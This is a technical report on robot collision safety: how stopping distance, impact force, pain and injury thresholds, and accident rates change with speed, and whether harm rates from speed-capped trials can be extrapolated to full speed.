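At reduced speed, the robot covers most of its stopping distance during the response time, so a slow trial is a poor test of the brakes. An eightfold increase in speed multiplies the stopping distance by 19. Payload and posture also affect stopping distance, because the same braking torque slows a heavily loaded, outstretched arm less quickly. The 2025 edition of Part 1 adds safety functions that limit stopping time and distance.

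*Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting* (Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues) uses a simpler rule based on a fixed maximum stopping time. A robot may approach a person no faster than the distance between them divided by that time. With the paper's example value of 0.5 seconds, a robot 30 cm away may approach at up to 0.6 m/s. The rule is safe only if the robot can stop within that time from its highest speed with its heaviest load.

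The rule also means the robot must nearly stop when someone is very close, so Lucci and colleagues add the speed at which contact would still meet the force limit. For a trapped upper arm and a robot with an effective mass of 14 kg, that speed is about 0.23 m/s. The robot could then approach at 0.83 m/s from 30 cm away and slow down enough before touching anyone.

Because stopping distance and contact force both grow with speed, a robot that stops short of a person at low speed can hit them with excessive force at a higher one. Suppose the 10 kg robot from the chest example has the braking figures in the table, and its stop triggers 15 cm from someone's chest. At 0.25 m/s, the arm stops 12 cm short. At 1 m/s, it covers 10 cm before it starts to brake, then hits the chest at 0.71 m/s with a force of 316 N, over the limit. A trial capped at 0.25 m/s would record no contact, so there would be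 no force to scale up.

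## What crash tests show about injury at different speeds

The contact formula gives the force of a blow but not the resulting injury, which is the last factor in the harm-rate formula. To study injury, researchers have used crash-test dummies, noted when volunteers start to feel pain, and struck pigs' feet with sharp metal. Their results suggest quite different safe speeds, mainly because the tests measure different degrees of harm.

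### Robots against crash-test dummies

*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes tests that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran at a car crash-test facility on its LWR III, a 14 kg arm built for work close to people. The arm struck the head of a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes, at speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s. The arm's effective mass in the chosen posture was about 4 kg.

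The best-known score from such tests is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which combines how hard the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Acceleration is in multiples of *g* and time is in seconds. The version used here covers intervals of up to 36 milliseconds. An average of 30 *g* over 10 milliseconds gives a score of about 49. On the scale used for car tests, a score of 650 means a 5% risk of serious injury and 1,000 means 20%. "Serious" means grade 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 (no injury) to 6.

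Haddadin and colleagues point out that two early papers on robot impacts used acceleration in m/s² instead of *g*. The injury formula raises acceleration to a power, so this mistake makes a blow look about 300 times worse.

With the correct units, every head, neck and chest score from the arm's impacts was in the lowest quarter of the best band in Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, even at 2 m/s. A simulation of the 2 m/s head impact gave a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) of about 29.

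### Why heavier robots hardly raise the score

*The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2008) extended the tests to heavier industrial robots, which struck a mechanical head. The medium robot (235 kg) and the largest (2,350 kg) had nearly the same injury scores. The smallest industrial robot, at 54 kg, scored lower than the 14 kg arm because its tool mount broke away on impact, so only 1.4 kg hit the head.

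The contact formula explains why the score levels off. If the robot is much heavier than the head, the reduced mass is almost equal to the mass of the head, and making the robot heavier still changes nothing. The share of the highest possible force that a robot reaches is

share = √(m_R ÷ (m_R + m_H))

For a 4.4 kg head, a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg produces 69% of the maximum, one with 17 kg produces 89%, and the medium robot, with 67 kg, produces 97%. Being hit by an extremely heavy robot at 2 m/s is roughly like running into a wall at that speed, which hurts but rarely causes a brain injury.

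Speed has a much larger effect. In the two-mass model, a faster robot produces proportionally higher accelerations over the same length of time, so HIC should grow in proportion to speed to the power 2.5. The largest robot's scores rose from 135 at 2.9 m/s to 246 at 3.7 m/s, a factor of 1.82, close to the predicted 1.84. By the same rule, the score would be about 53 at 2 m/s and 0.3 at 0.25 m/s.

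Car crash tests usually start at about 10 m/s. At that speed, the rule gives an HIC score 56 times as high as at 2 m/s, which is why scores stayed so low in the robot tests. Engineers developed HIC to separate life-threatening head injuries from the rest, so a low score is little help in judging the risk of lesser injuries.

### A blow that ends before the robot can react

At 2 m/s, the force peak on the dummy's head lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds and was practically over before the torque in the robot's joints began to rise. Haddadin and colleagues also tried a nearly ideal trigger for the robot's reaction, an acceleration sensor at the point of impact, with a controller that could change its behaviour within a millisecond. The injury scores were the same as with no reaction.

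The motors are too weak to stop the arm during such a short impact. Stopping an effective mass of 4 kg from 2 m/s in 5 milliseconds takes 1,600 N, and this arm is built to lift a load of about 14 kg, which weighs about 140 N. Soft padding on the arm softens the blow, but more flexible joints wouldn't, because the arm's outer links are already decoupled from the motors' inertia during an impact this short.

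Collision detection is more effective for softer body parts, where contact lasts longer. In *Collision Detection and Reaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues found that it reduced contact forces on the chest and arm in tests at up to 2.7 m/s. It also protected the dummy's neck. After a head impact at only 0.2 m/s, a robot arm without collision detection kept pushing and bent the neck with steadily growing force, while an arm with detection gave way.

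### Facial fractures

The dummy tests recorded forces in the kilonewton range, enough to break some facial bones. Haddadin and colleagues therefore simulated impacts on individual bones. A heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 m/s could break any of the facial and cranial bones they considered except the forehead, which withstood impacts at up to about 2 m/s.

The upper jaw breaks at about 660 N and has a stiffness of roughly 100 N/mm. For a very heavy robot hitting a 4.4 kg head, the contact formula gives a force of 166 N at 0.25 m/s and 663 N at 1 m/s. A trial at 0.25 m/s would therefore show no fractures, even though 1 m/s would be enough to cause one. A robot with an effective mass of 4 kg would reach the fracture force at about 1.4 m/s.

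These estimates are deliberately pessimistic because they use the stiffest bones in the literature. For the forehead, the model predicts a fracture from a 10 J blow, but cadaver heads usually did not fracture in drops of up to 50 J. An experiment with an impactor, however, found forehead fractures at 37 J. The DLR researchers think their force limits may be too strict by a factor of about two.

With its collision reaction switched off, the LWR III also struck a volunteer, causing no injury at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, or at up to 1.5 m/s on the head. This supports the dummy results for a light, blunt arm, but a test on one person can't show how often such impacts would injure others.

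### Trapped heads and chests

The robot's mass matters again when the person can't recoil. The table gives simulated results for impacts at 2 m/s, with each robot braking as hard as it can after contact. The chest figures come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger.

| Robot weight | Effective mass | Force on trapped upper jaw | Force on trapped chest | Chest compression |
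|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 4 kg | 1.2 kN | 0.7 kN | 14 mm |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 2.2 kN | 0.9 kN | 31 mm |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 5.1 kN | 2.8–2.9 kN | 66–67 mm |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23.6 kN | 14.3–15.5 kN | 228–245 mm |

All four robots would break the jaw. The chest compression corresponds to no injury for the two lighter robots, a grade 2 injury for the 235 kg robot and a grade 6 injury for the largest. The exact figures for the largest robot are not very informative, because its compression of more than 20 cm is about the whole depth of a chest.

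At 1 m/s, the lightest arm put 0.6 kN on the trapped jaw, just below the fracture force. Doubling the speed doubled the force, as the contact formula predicts, and changed the outcome from no fracture to a fracture.

A light arm can also do serious damage while its hand is moving slowly. The force a joint torque produces depends on the arm's posture, and at full stretch the force along the arm is theoretically unlimited. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a rigid version of the LWR III could break a trapped upper jaw even if it first touched the face about 27 cm before full stretch.

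Collision detection works well here because the force builds up slowly. A trigger at 10% of the maximum joint torque reduced the dangerous zone to about 2 cm. In a fuller simulation with flexible joints and a trigger at 2%, the arm backed off before the force reached the fracture level at any contact point. A speed cap on the hand would give much less protection. HIC wouldn't register the danger because the head barely accelerates. A capped trial with an instrumented post near the end of the arm's reach could measure this hazard directly.

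### How hard a blow has to be to hurt

The biomechanical limits in the industrial standard are meant to prevent pain, which is much less severe than the injuries in car tests. According to Zanella and colleagues, the University of Mainz study used to set them measured when slow, sustained pressure became painful for 100 healthy adults. The limits for blunt contact have a weaker basis. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that these limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on people.

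In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, though not every volunteer at every place. For slow pinching, an operator turned a crank that pressed a block or a foam pad into the body until the volunteer released it. For impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". Sleep masks and headphones kept volunteers from tensing before the blow.

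The pendulum could reach only 1.25 m/s. If a blow at that speed didn't hurt, the person's pain threshold was censored, like the force in a robot log that ends at a force stop. For everyone else, the test gave only a range for the threshold, between the last painless blow and the first painful one.

For blunt impacts on the back of the hand, their fitted curve gives

share of people in pain = 1 ÷ (1 + (191 N ÷ force)^3.85)

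Combining this curve with the forces calculated earlier for a 10 kg robot hitting a free hand shows roughly how pain depends on speed.

| Speed | Peak force | Share of people who feel pain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 52 N | under 1% |
| 0.5 m/s | 103 N | 9% |
| 1 m/s | 206 N | 57% |
| 2 m/s | 412 N | 95% |

Doubling the speed from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s multiplies the share by more than ten, but doubling the speed from 1 to 2 m/s less than doubles the share. The first row is the least certain because it depends on the tail of a curve fitted to data from 40 people.

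Behrens and colleagues propose setting each limit at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, following the existing pressure limits. Contact at that force is within the limit but would cause at least slight pain in three quarters of people.

The proposed limit for impacts on the breastbone is 110 N, compared with 280 N for the chest in the current standard. The 10 kg robot from the earlier chest example hits with 112 N at 0.25 m/s, so the proposed limit would lower its permitted speed from 0.63 m/s to just under 0.25 m/s. The limit for the back of the hand would fall only slightly, from 280 to 250 N, and the limit for the forehead would rise slightly.

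Pain thresholds differ widely between studies, so it is unclear how far any single limit can be trusted. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz pressure tests on a control group of 11 people, using the same kind of block. The Mainz thresholds were nearly three times as high as the control group's on average, and almost seven times as high for the abdomen. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* and got results much closer to the control group's. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, also found large differences between studies and attributes them to different contact conditions.

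Behrens and Zimmermann found that soft tissue was stiffer in the pendulum tests than under slow pinching. An impact force calculated from stiffness measured by pressing slowly would therefore be too low.

### Edged and pointed tools on pig tissue

Because volunteers can't take part in tests meant to cut them, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, used pig dew claws, the small side toes, as stand-ins for fingers. They dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg at up to 2 m/s onto claws resting on a fixed surface. The weights ended in a straight wedge, a pointed corner or a sheet of metal 1.5 mm thick.

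In a second experiment, the target could recoil. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) mounted pig feet on a pendulum with the effective mass of a human arm and struck them with another pendulum that stood in for the robot. The robot's effective mass ranged from 3 to 9 kg. The table shows how often the blows cut the skin. The two ends of each range are the results for a 2.6 kg and a 6.4 kg arm.

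| Shape | All speeds up to 2 m/s | Below 1 m/s | Below 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 20–32% | 0–8% | 0% |
| Pointed corner | 54–63% | 25–32% | 0–17% |
| Thin sheet | 40–41% | 6% | 0% |

Damage to tendons or bone occurred in up to 5% of the tests, and never below 1 m/s. All these percentages are averages over the masses and speeds tested. A robot that always hit at 2 m/s would presumably cut skin more often than the percentage in the first column, because that average includes slower impacts.

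Tissue was much easier to injure when it was trapped. In the drop tests, the standard's reduced speed of 0.25 m/s was more than enough to cut the skin, so holding a robot to that speed doesn't make a sharp tool safe for a trapped finger. The weights that left only imprints at low speed were mostly lighter than 4 kg. When the target could recoil, it took more than twice the mass or speed to cause the same injuries.

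The angle of impact also affects the risk of injury. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports another 1,080 tests in which the tool slid along the skin. The tool caused a cut, an abrasion or a deeper injury in 11% of tests at 45 degrees and 19% at 70 degrees. Sliding blows needed more than twice the energy of square-on blows to injure the skin.

Dead pig tissue is only an approximate substitute for a living hand. It can't show whether a blow would have caused a bruise, and slaughterhouses treat the skin with heat, which toughens it. The drop tests included chicken legs for comparison. The wedge cut pig skin at an average of 1,279 N and chicken skin at 93 N. Skin on the back of the human hand is thicker than chicken skin, so the force needed to cut it probably lies between those two values, which is a very wide range. Pig bone looks like a better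 match, since the forces that damaged it were similar to those that broke the fingers of human cadavers.

### From an injury database to a permitted speed

To use such a database, an engineer first identifies the sharpest part that could touch someone and whether it could trap a hand, then calculates the robot's effective mass along its path. The database gives the highest speed at which that shape and mass caused no unacceptable injury, and the engineer sets the robot's speed below it. If that is too slow for the job, the engineer can choose an arm posture with a lower effective mass.

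Kirschner and colleagues tested a Phillips screwdriver and a circuit board that could pin a finger against a wall. They chose a robot arm posture with an effective mass of 1.5 kg for the screwdriver and 1.9 kg for the board, and accepted imprints but no cuts. The permitted speeds were 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. The real arm then hit pig claws 16 times with the screwdriver and 13 times with the board without breaking the skin.

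The 2026 database simplifies the lookup by giving a maximum energy *E* for each shape, from which the speed follows:

permitted speed = √(2 × *E* ÷ effective mass)

For sliding blows to a hand that can recoil, the thresholds are 0.78 J for the pointed corner, 1.10 J for the sheet and 2.68 J for the wedge.

| Effective mass | Pointed corner | Thin sheet | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 0.72 m/s | 0.86 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
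| 6 kg | 0.51 m/s | 0.61 m/s | 0.95 m/s |
| 9 kg | 0.42 m/s | 0.49 m/s | 0.77 m/s |

An engineer shouldn't use these speeds as they stand. A square-on blow needs less than half the energy to injure, which lowers every speed in the table by about 30% or more. Kirschner and colleagues recommend planning for that case. Most of the speeds are also below 1 m/s, the slowest speed in the sliding tests, so they depend on the assumption that a slow, heavy blow does the same damage as a fast, light one of equal energy.

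The threshold for the pointed corner is especially doubtful. The weakest blow in those tests carried about 0.7 J, so the tests could not have revealed an injury threshold well below 0.78 J. The thresholds are also set at the 5th percentile of the energies that caused injury, so some risk of injury remains below them.

### How much harm a speed limit should allow

The 2006 edition of ISO 10218 allowed people to work with a robot if its speed was at most 0.25 m/s, its power at most 80 W, or its static force at most 150 N. Haddadin and colleagues called these caps unnecessarily restrictive, by more than a factor of ten for blunt impacts. They acknowledged that the speed cap was meant to give people time to get out of the way, which crash tests don't measure.

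Their case is strongest for a light, blunt arm that hits someone who can recoil. In their own simulations, heavy robots began causing facial fractures at 0.5 m/s, only twice the cap. They also noted that sharp tools would need stricter limits than the standard's. In the studies they collected, a knife pierced bare skin at an average of 76.5 N, about half the force the standard allowed.

Pain-based limits are based on the principle that contact with a robot shouldn't injure anyone. Behrens and colleagues expect these limits to lead to slow robots and ask whether the lost productivity is justified. In early studies, bruising or swelling began at about three times the force that first caused pain. If force grows in proportion to speed, a limit based on bruising would allow roughly triple the speed, or about 0.74 m/s instead of 0.25 m/s for the 10 kg robot and the breastbone.

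Much of this dispute is about what people should have to put up with, so better crash tests can't settle it. Being knocked slightly every hour at work is very different from being knocked slightly once a year, even if every knock stays below the same force limit. Any extrapolation from a capped trial also depends on which severity of injury is chosen. As speed rises from 0.25 to 1 m/s, the estimated share of blows to the hand that are painful rises from almost none to more than half, while the risk of a serious brain injury stays close to zero.

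### Children, frail people, falls and higher speeds

The volunteers in the main pain study were healthy and of working age, and its doctors ruled out impacts on the side of the neck as too dangerous. Haddadin and colleagues warn that the bone data they used vary widely and can't be applied to children or elderly people. An arm that would hit an adult in the chest could hit a child in the face. Kirschner and colleagues list a 2013 study that used data from car accidents to estimate how mobile robots might injure children, but their own tests cover only the hand and arm of an adult.

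The DLR tests also left out secondary impacts, such as hitting the floor after a robot knocks someone over. A floor, like the wall in the earlier comparison, acts like an extremely heavy robot. A person who falls stiffly, like the toppling humanoid described earlier, can hit the floor head first at about 7 m/s. Extending the largest robot's HIC scores to that speed gives about 1,200, well into the range where serious head injury is a concern. The true score depends on the floor and on how the person falls. But a push that is harmless in itself could cause such a fall in someone unsteady on their feet, and the robot's speed would have little effect on how hard they landed.

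The tests also stop well below the speeds some industrial robots reach. The pain study went up to 1.25 m/s, the pig tests to about 2 m/s, and the mechanical head tests to 3.7 m/s. Above those speeds, an engineer has to rely on the contact model, which fails once a bone breaks. The broken bone resists much less, so the arm can push into the tissue behind it and cause a worse injury than the calculated force suggests.

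## What accident records and full-speed incidents show

Accident records cover the whole sequence from failure to injury for robots doing their ordinary jobs around people, while crash tests measure only how a specific impact affects a specific part of the body. Most of the robots in these records repeat fixed programs instead of following learned policies, and none of the main studies breaks injuries down by robot speed. But the records do show which kinds of accident cause serious harm when speed and force aren't capped.

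### Injuries per robot

Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety* gives an injury rate for Germany. David Brandt, a technology officer at the company, divided the number of robot accidents that kept someone off work for at least three days by the estimated number of industrial robots in use. For 2020, the rate was 0.00043 accidents per robot, or one for every 2,300 robots. It had fallen by an average of 6 to 7% a year since 2013. Brandt works for a robot maker, but the accident counts come from DGUV and the robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics.

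The denominator is the number of robots, so a robot that works alone behind a fence counts as much as one that hands parts to a person all day. If a robot runs 4,000 hours a year, the German figure is equivalent to one accident per 9 million or so operating hours, far more than any capped trial could cover. If people are within reach of the robot for 1% of that time, and all the accidents happen then, there is one accident per 93,000 or so hours of exposure. A robot that works beside people all day should be compared with the second figure, but that figure depends on a guess about exposure.

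DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015) covers an earlier period, from 2005 to 2012, and counts serious accidents, such as those causing death or the loss of a limb, separately. There were 2,210 accidents that led to more than three days off work, and 59 of them, or one in 37, were serious. Germany had between 126,000 and 162,000 robots in those years, which suggests an overall accident rate of roughly 0.2% per robot per year. That is more than four times Brandt's figure for 2020, but DGUV also counted accidents on simpler handling machines, so the true rate for robots was lower.

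Other countries' records mostly lack the denominator needed to calculate injury rates. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 robot injury claims, the largest collection so far, but gives no rates because reliable employee numbers weren't available for all the firms. The count is also too low, since many very large employers insure themselves and some workers never file a claim.

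At the German rate, all the robots counted in Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) would cause about 2,150 such accidents a year. The real number could be much higher. Suresh and colleagues cite research showing that injury rates in developing countries rose in the first years of robot use and fell later as safety rules became established.

Robots also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. According to EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries*, researchers who studied US workplaces from 2005 to 2011 linked an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers to about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers. This supports installing robots, but it doesn't help an engineer predict how badly a particular robot will hurt someone.

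### Trapping accounts for most deaths

About 85% of the Ohio claims involved no more than a week off work, but six claims for permanent total disability made up 49% of the total cost. Many of the claims had little to do with a moving robot. About a fifth were for overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting robot parts, and a tenth were for slips, trips and falls. In at least 19% of the claims, the robot had no power at the time.

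Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, classified 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019.

| Source | Cases | Caught or crushed | Struck or in a collision | During maintenance |
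|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | 1,076 injury claims | 13% | 43% | not recorded |
| Lee and colleagues | 369 injuries | 52% | 36% | 43% |
| Layne | 41 deaths | 61% | 12% | 59% |

The two American studies use the same injury codes, so their figures can be compared directly, but the Korean categories differ. Caught-in accidents, in which equipment catches or compresses part of the body, make up 13% of the Ohio claims and 61% of the US deaths. Struck-by accidents, in which an object or machine strikes someone, make up 28% of the claims and 12% of the deaths. (The table adds the claims in which a worker bumped into something.) If Ohio's claims are typical of the country, caught-in accidents cause about ten times as many deaths per recorded injury as struck-by accidents.

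This fits the physics of clamping, since a trapped person can't recoil and the motors may keep pushing. It also means a capped trial with nothing fixed near the robot leaves out the situation behind most deaths.

Hands and fingers were the most common site of injury in the Korean data, at 31%, followed by the head and face at 24%. The head and face figure is a reason to doubt safety cases that exclude head contact based on how engineers expect people to stand. In many of these accidents, the worker was clearing debris from a running robot or checking a product, and may well have been leaning in.

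*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers only severe US injuries and identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while those with mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures. Employers have to report these cases to OSHA, but the data have large gaps. The reporting system covers only 32 of 54 US states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which uses data from the same system.

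### Maintenance accidents at production speed

In the Korean data, 43% of the accidents happened during maintenance and another 11% during installation or preparation. The remaining 46% happened in operation, but typically while someone was doing something unusual, such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly. In the US, 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. In 12 of the 17 maintenance deaths where the records describe the task, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. None of these studies gives a separate figure for programming.

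Robots often run at reduced speed during programming and maintenance, but individual cases suggest that accidents during this work should not be treated as evidence about slow robots. Layne describes a moulding machine that started its automatic cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools, and a driverless forklift that reactivated and crushed someone who was removing debris from it. Both machines had resumed normal operation while people were still doing maintenance.

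The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a similar death in March 2018. A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell, asked the operator to restart the equipment, and watched three robots complete two cycles. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, where a probe pierced the skull.

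Nobody can use these records to compare injury rates at 250 mm/s and at full speed. Suresh and colleagues tried to establish whether each robot had a cage and whether it had power, but 55% of the claims contained too little information to determine even whether there was a cage. A worker's short description of an accident is still less likely to include the robot's speed.

The maintenance figures do matter for learned policies in another way. If jams and stalls bring people into the robot's reach, a policy that jams more often increases exposure. Someone has to go in and clear a stall, even one under a force limit that engineers may consider a safe failure. A capped trial can measure how often people go in to clear stalls and whether they stop the robot properly first.

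### The lawsuit against Figure AI

There is much less public evidence on robots run by learned policies. The most detailed claims about dangerous forces come from a lawsuit against Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots for workplaces and homes. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

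Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) quotes the complaint as saying that a robot "carved a ¼-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction". It is unclear from the quote whether the gash was a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep or long. Either way, estimating the force on a person from this damage would require knowing the thickness of the steel and which part of the robot hit the door.

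*The Perils of Accelerationism*, from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, gives further details, but it is a weak source because it is a summary of the complaint that ChatGPT wrote. According to the summary, an employee was right beside the refrigerator, and the company's Figure 02 robot allegedly produced forces twenty times the pain threshold in the ISO specification during impact tests in mid-2025. Gruendel estimated that the robot could exert more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

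The force claim is at least physically plausible. The specification's lowest force limit is 65 N, for the face. Twenty times that is 1,300 N, about double the force that breaks an upper jaw. The 10 kg robot from the earlier calculations would need to move at about 2.7 m/s to produce that force, but at 250 mm/s it would exceed the limit by less than a factor of two. If the allegation is true, a trial at reduced speed could have made the robot look only slightly too forceful. But the summary doesn't give the speed, the body part or the robot's posture in the tests, so nobody can scale the result to other conditions.

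If the refrigerator incident happened as alleged, the malfunctioning robot reached a spot next to a person without touching them. Even with a perfect record of the incident, a company would need to know how many hours its robots had run near people to calculate a rate. The summary also includes an allegation that Figure did not track near misses at all. These accounts date from around the time the case was filed and contain no evidence that a court has examined.

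### Humanoid incidents in 2026

News reports from 2026 add two anecdotes. In September, a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree kicked out during a test and nearly hit an engineer in the face, according to iefimerida.gr's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026). In August, Landymore's *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (2026) described a Chinese robot that slammed into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks.

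These incidents confirm that a humanoid can fail violently when it moves fast, and that the person closest to it may be an engineer running a test. They are almost no help in estimating how often this happens. News outlets are more likely to report a robot that kicks at someone's head than one that bumps a table, so published reports overrepresent violent failures, just as capped trials overrepresent mild ones. The effect of slowing the robot down would also depend on the cause of the failure. A sudden kick could come from a learned policy, a remote operator's mistake or a faulty sensor.

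Better evidence may come from humanoids that work close to people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes one that Agility Robotics designed for such work and unveiled in September. To show whether the design works, its operators would have to publish the hours it spends near people, its speed during those hours and every contact, including the harmless ones. A count of injuries alone would have the same weakness as the Ohio data.

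### Heinrich's ratio

Serious injuries are rare, so safety managers have long tried to predict them from minor ones. The idea goes back to 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. If this held for robots, an engineer could count harmless bumps in a capped trial and divide by 300 to estimate the number of major injuries.

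Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, distinguishes the descriptive claim that minor injuries are more common than serious ones from the predictive claim that cutting minor injuries will cut serious ones in proportion. People often confuse the two. Few people dispute the descriptive claim, and *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) finds a rough pyramid of this kind in European accident statistics.

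The claim that minor injuries predict serious ones has held up less well. Krause told a conference of safety engineers that minor injuries had fallen steadily over ten years while serious injuries and deaths had stayed the same, The Safety Mag reported. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Taubitz, a former safety director at General Motors, recalls noticing in the late 1980s that the hazards that killed workers had nothing to do with the ones that caused sprains and strains. Senior managers resisted this because they believed in Heinrich's triangle. Marriott argues in *Triangular fallacy* that there are few, if any, causal links between minor and major accidents, so working on the minor ones takes attention away from the real dangers.

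The best evidence against the critics comes from mining. In *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used data from more than 25,000 establishments and found that minor incidents at a site are associated with later deaths there, although the shape of the triangle depended on how they divided injuries by severity. In *The "Safety Triangle"* (2018), Yorio concludes that the theory is useful but complicated. This association is compatible with much of the criticism, because a badly run mine can have many sprains and many deaths even if the two have different immediate causes.

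Heinrich's defenders can also point out that the ratio was for accidents of the same kind, so nobody should expect back strains to predict crushed skulls. On this reading, the ratio might still work if an engineer applies it to one kind of accident at a time.

The trends in robot accidents give mixed support to the critics. Ohio's yearly robot claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, but US robot deaths stayed between seven and nine in each five-year period from 1998 to 2017. With so few deaths, a moderate fall could easily go unnoticed, and deaths per robot may well have fallen as the number of robots grew. In Ohio, claims involving more than a week off work fell by 61%, compared with 48% for minor claims.

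The types of accident give the critics firmer support. Suppose that the Ohio claims and the US deaths describe the same population of robots, and that deaths of each type fall in proportion to injuries of that type. Halving struck-by accidents would then cut claims by 14% and deaths by 6%, while halving caught-in accidents would cut claims by 7% and deaths by 30%. A manager who looked only at the number of claims would therefore target struck-by accidents, even though halving caught-in accidents would prevent more deaths.

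### Counting bumps at low speed

Most bumps in a capped trial are probably free impacts. A team could eliminate nearly all of them and still have a robot that traps a hand against a fixture once a year. So it makes sense to count contacts by type, and to treat one light squeeze against a table as a more important warning than a dozen nudges in open space.

Even for the same type of contact, the ratio of painful to painless contacts depends on speed. In the earlier estimate for a 10 kg robot hitting a free hand, fewer than 1% of blows hurt at 0.25 m/s and 57% hurt at 1 m/s. Applying the ratio measured at the lower speed would therefore underestimate painful contacts at the higher speed by a factor of more than 50. Heinrich's ratio has no term for speed because it describes workplaces where the machines keep running as they did before.

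In the harm-rate formula, a bump is evidence about failure and contact, but not about harm. A policy that misjudges where the edge of a table is could nudge someone harmlessly in one run and crush a finger in another. The mistake is worth finding and fixing even if nobody knows the ratio between the two outcomes. To estimate the chance of harm, an engineer also needs to know the speed, the effective mass and what is behind the body part.

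A useful record of a bump therefore includes those details, along with the failure that led to it. People seldom write them down when nobody was hurt, and they may stop reporting bumps altogether once they get used to them. A robot with contact sensing can avoid this underreporting by logging every touch above its detection threshold, but a camera or a human observer has to record whether the person had a wall behind them.

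## Whether a harm rate measured under caps can be scaled to full speed

Manufacturers often have to predict how a product will fail under conditions they haven't tested. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have eight months to test parts that must last 10 or 15 years. In accelerated life testing, engineers run such parts hotter, faster or at a higher voltage than normal, and use the early failures to estimate how long the parts would last in ordinary use. Capped robot trials have to extrapolate in the opposite direction, from low stress to high, which is harder.

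### Lessons from accelerated life testing

The calculation uses an acceleration factor:

life in use = acceleration factor × life in the test

A washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week would last about 10 months at 112 loads a week, 14 times the rate, but only if it wears out after the same number of loads at either rate.

Escobar and Meeker's guidelines include that a test must produce the failure mode that occurs in use. They describe a test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) at six temperatures and two currents, meant to predict their life at 20 °C and 20 mA. At the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 mA, a new failure mode appeared. Including those results gave physically impossible lifetimes for normal use, so the engineers left that setting out of the final analysis. A similar problem occurred with an electromagnet's insulation at the highest of five test voltages,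 probably because heat built up.

The LED engineers could at least see and examine the unwanted failures. A capped trial doesn't test the high-stress conditions, so an extra failure mode may first appear after deployment, even if the slow-speed data looked normal.

Even with a single failure mode, an extrapolated estimate can depend heavily on the assumed relationship between stress and life. Engineers tested metal springs for up to 5 million cycles to estimate when a tenth of them would break at a compression of 20 mils (0.5 mm). A power law linking life to compression gave 900 million cycles, and an exponential curve gave 84 million. The data fitted the power law better but couldn't rule out the exponential curve. Experience with similar materials also favoured the power law, but Escobar and Meeker note that a cautious designer could still use the lower figure.

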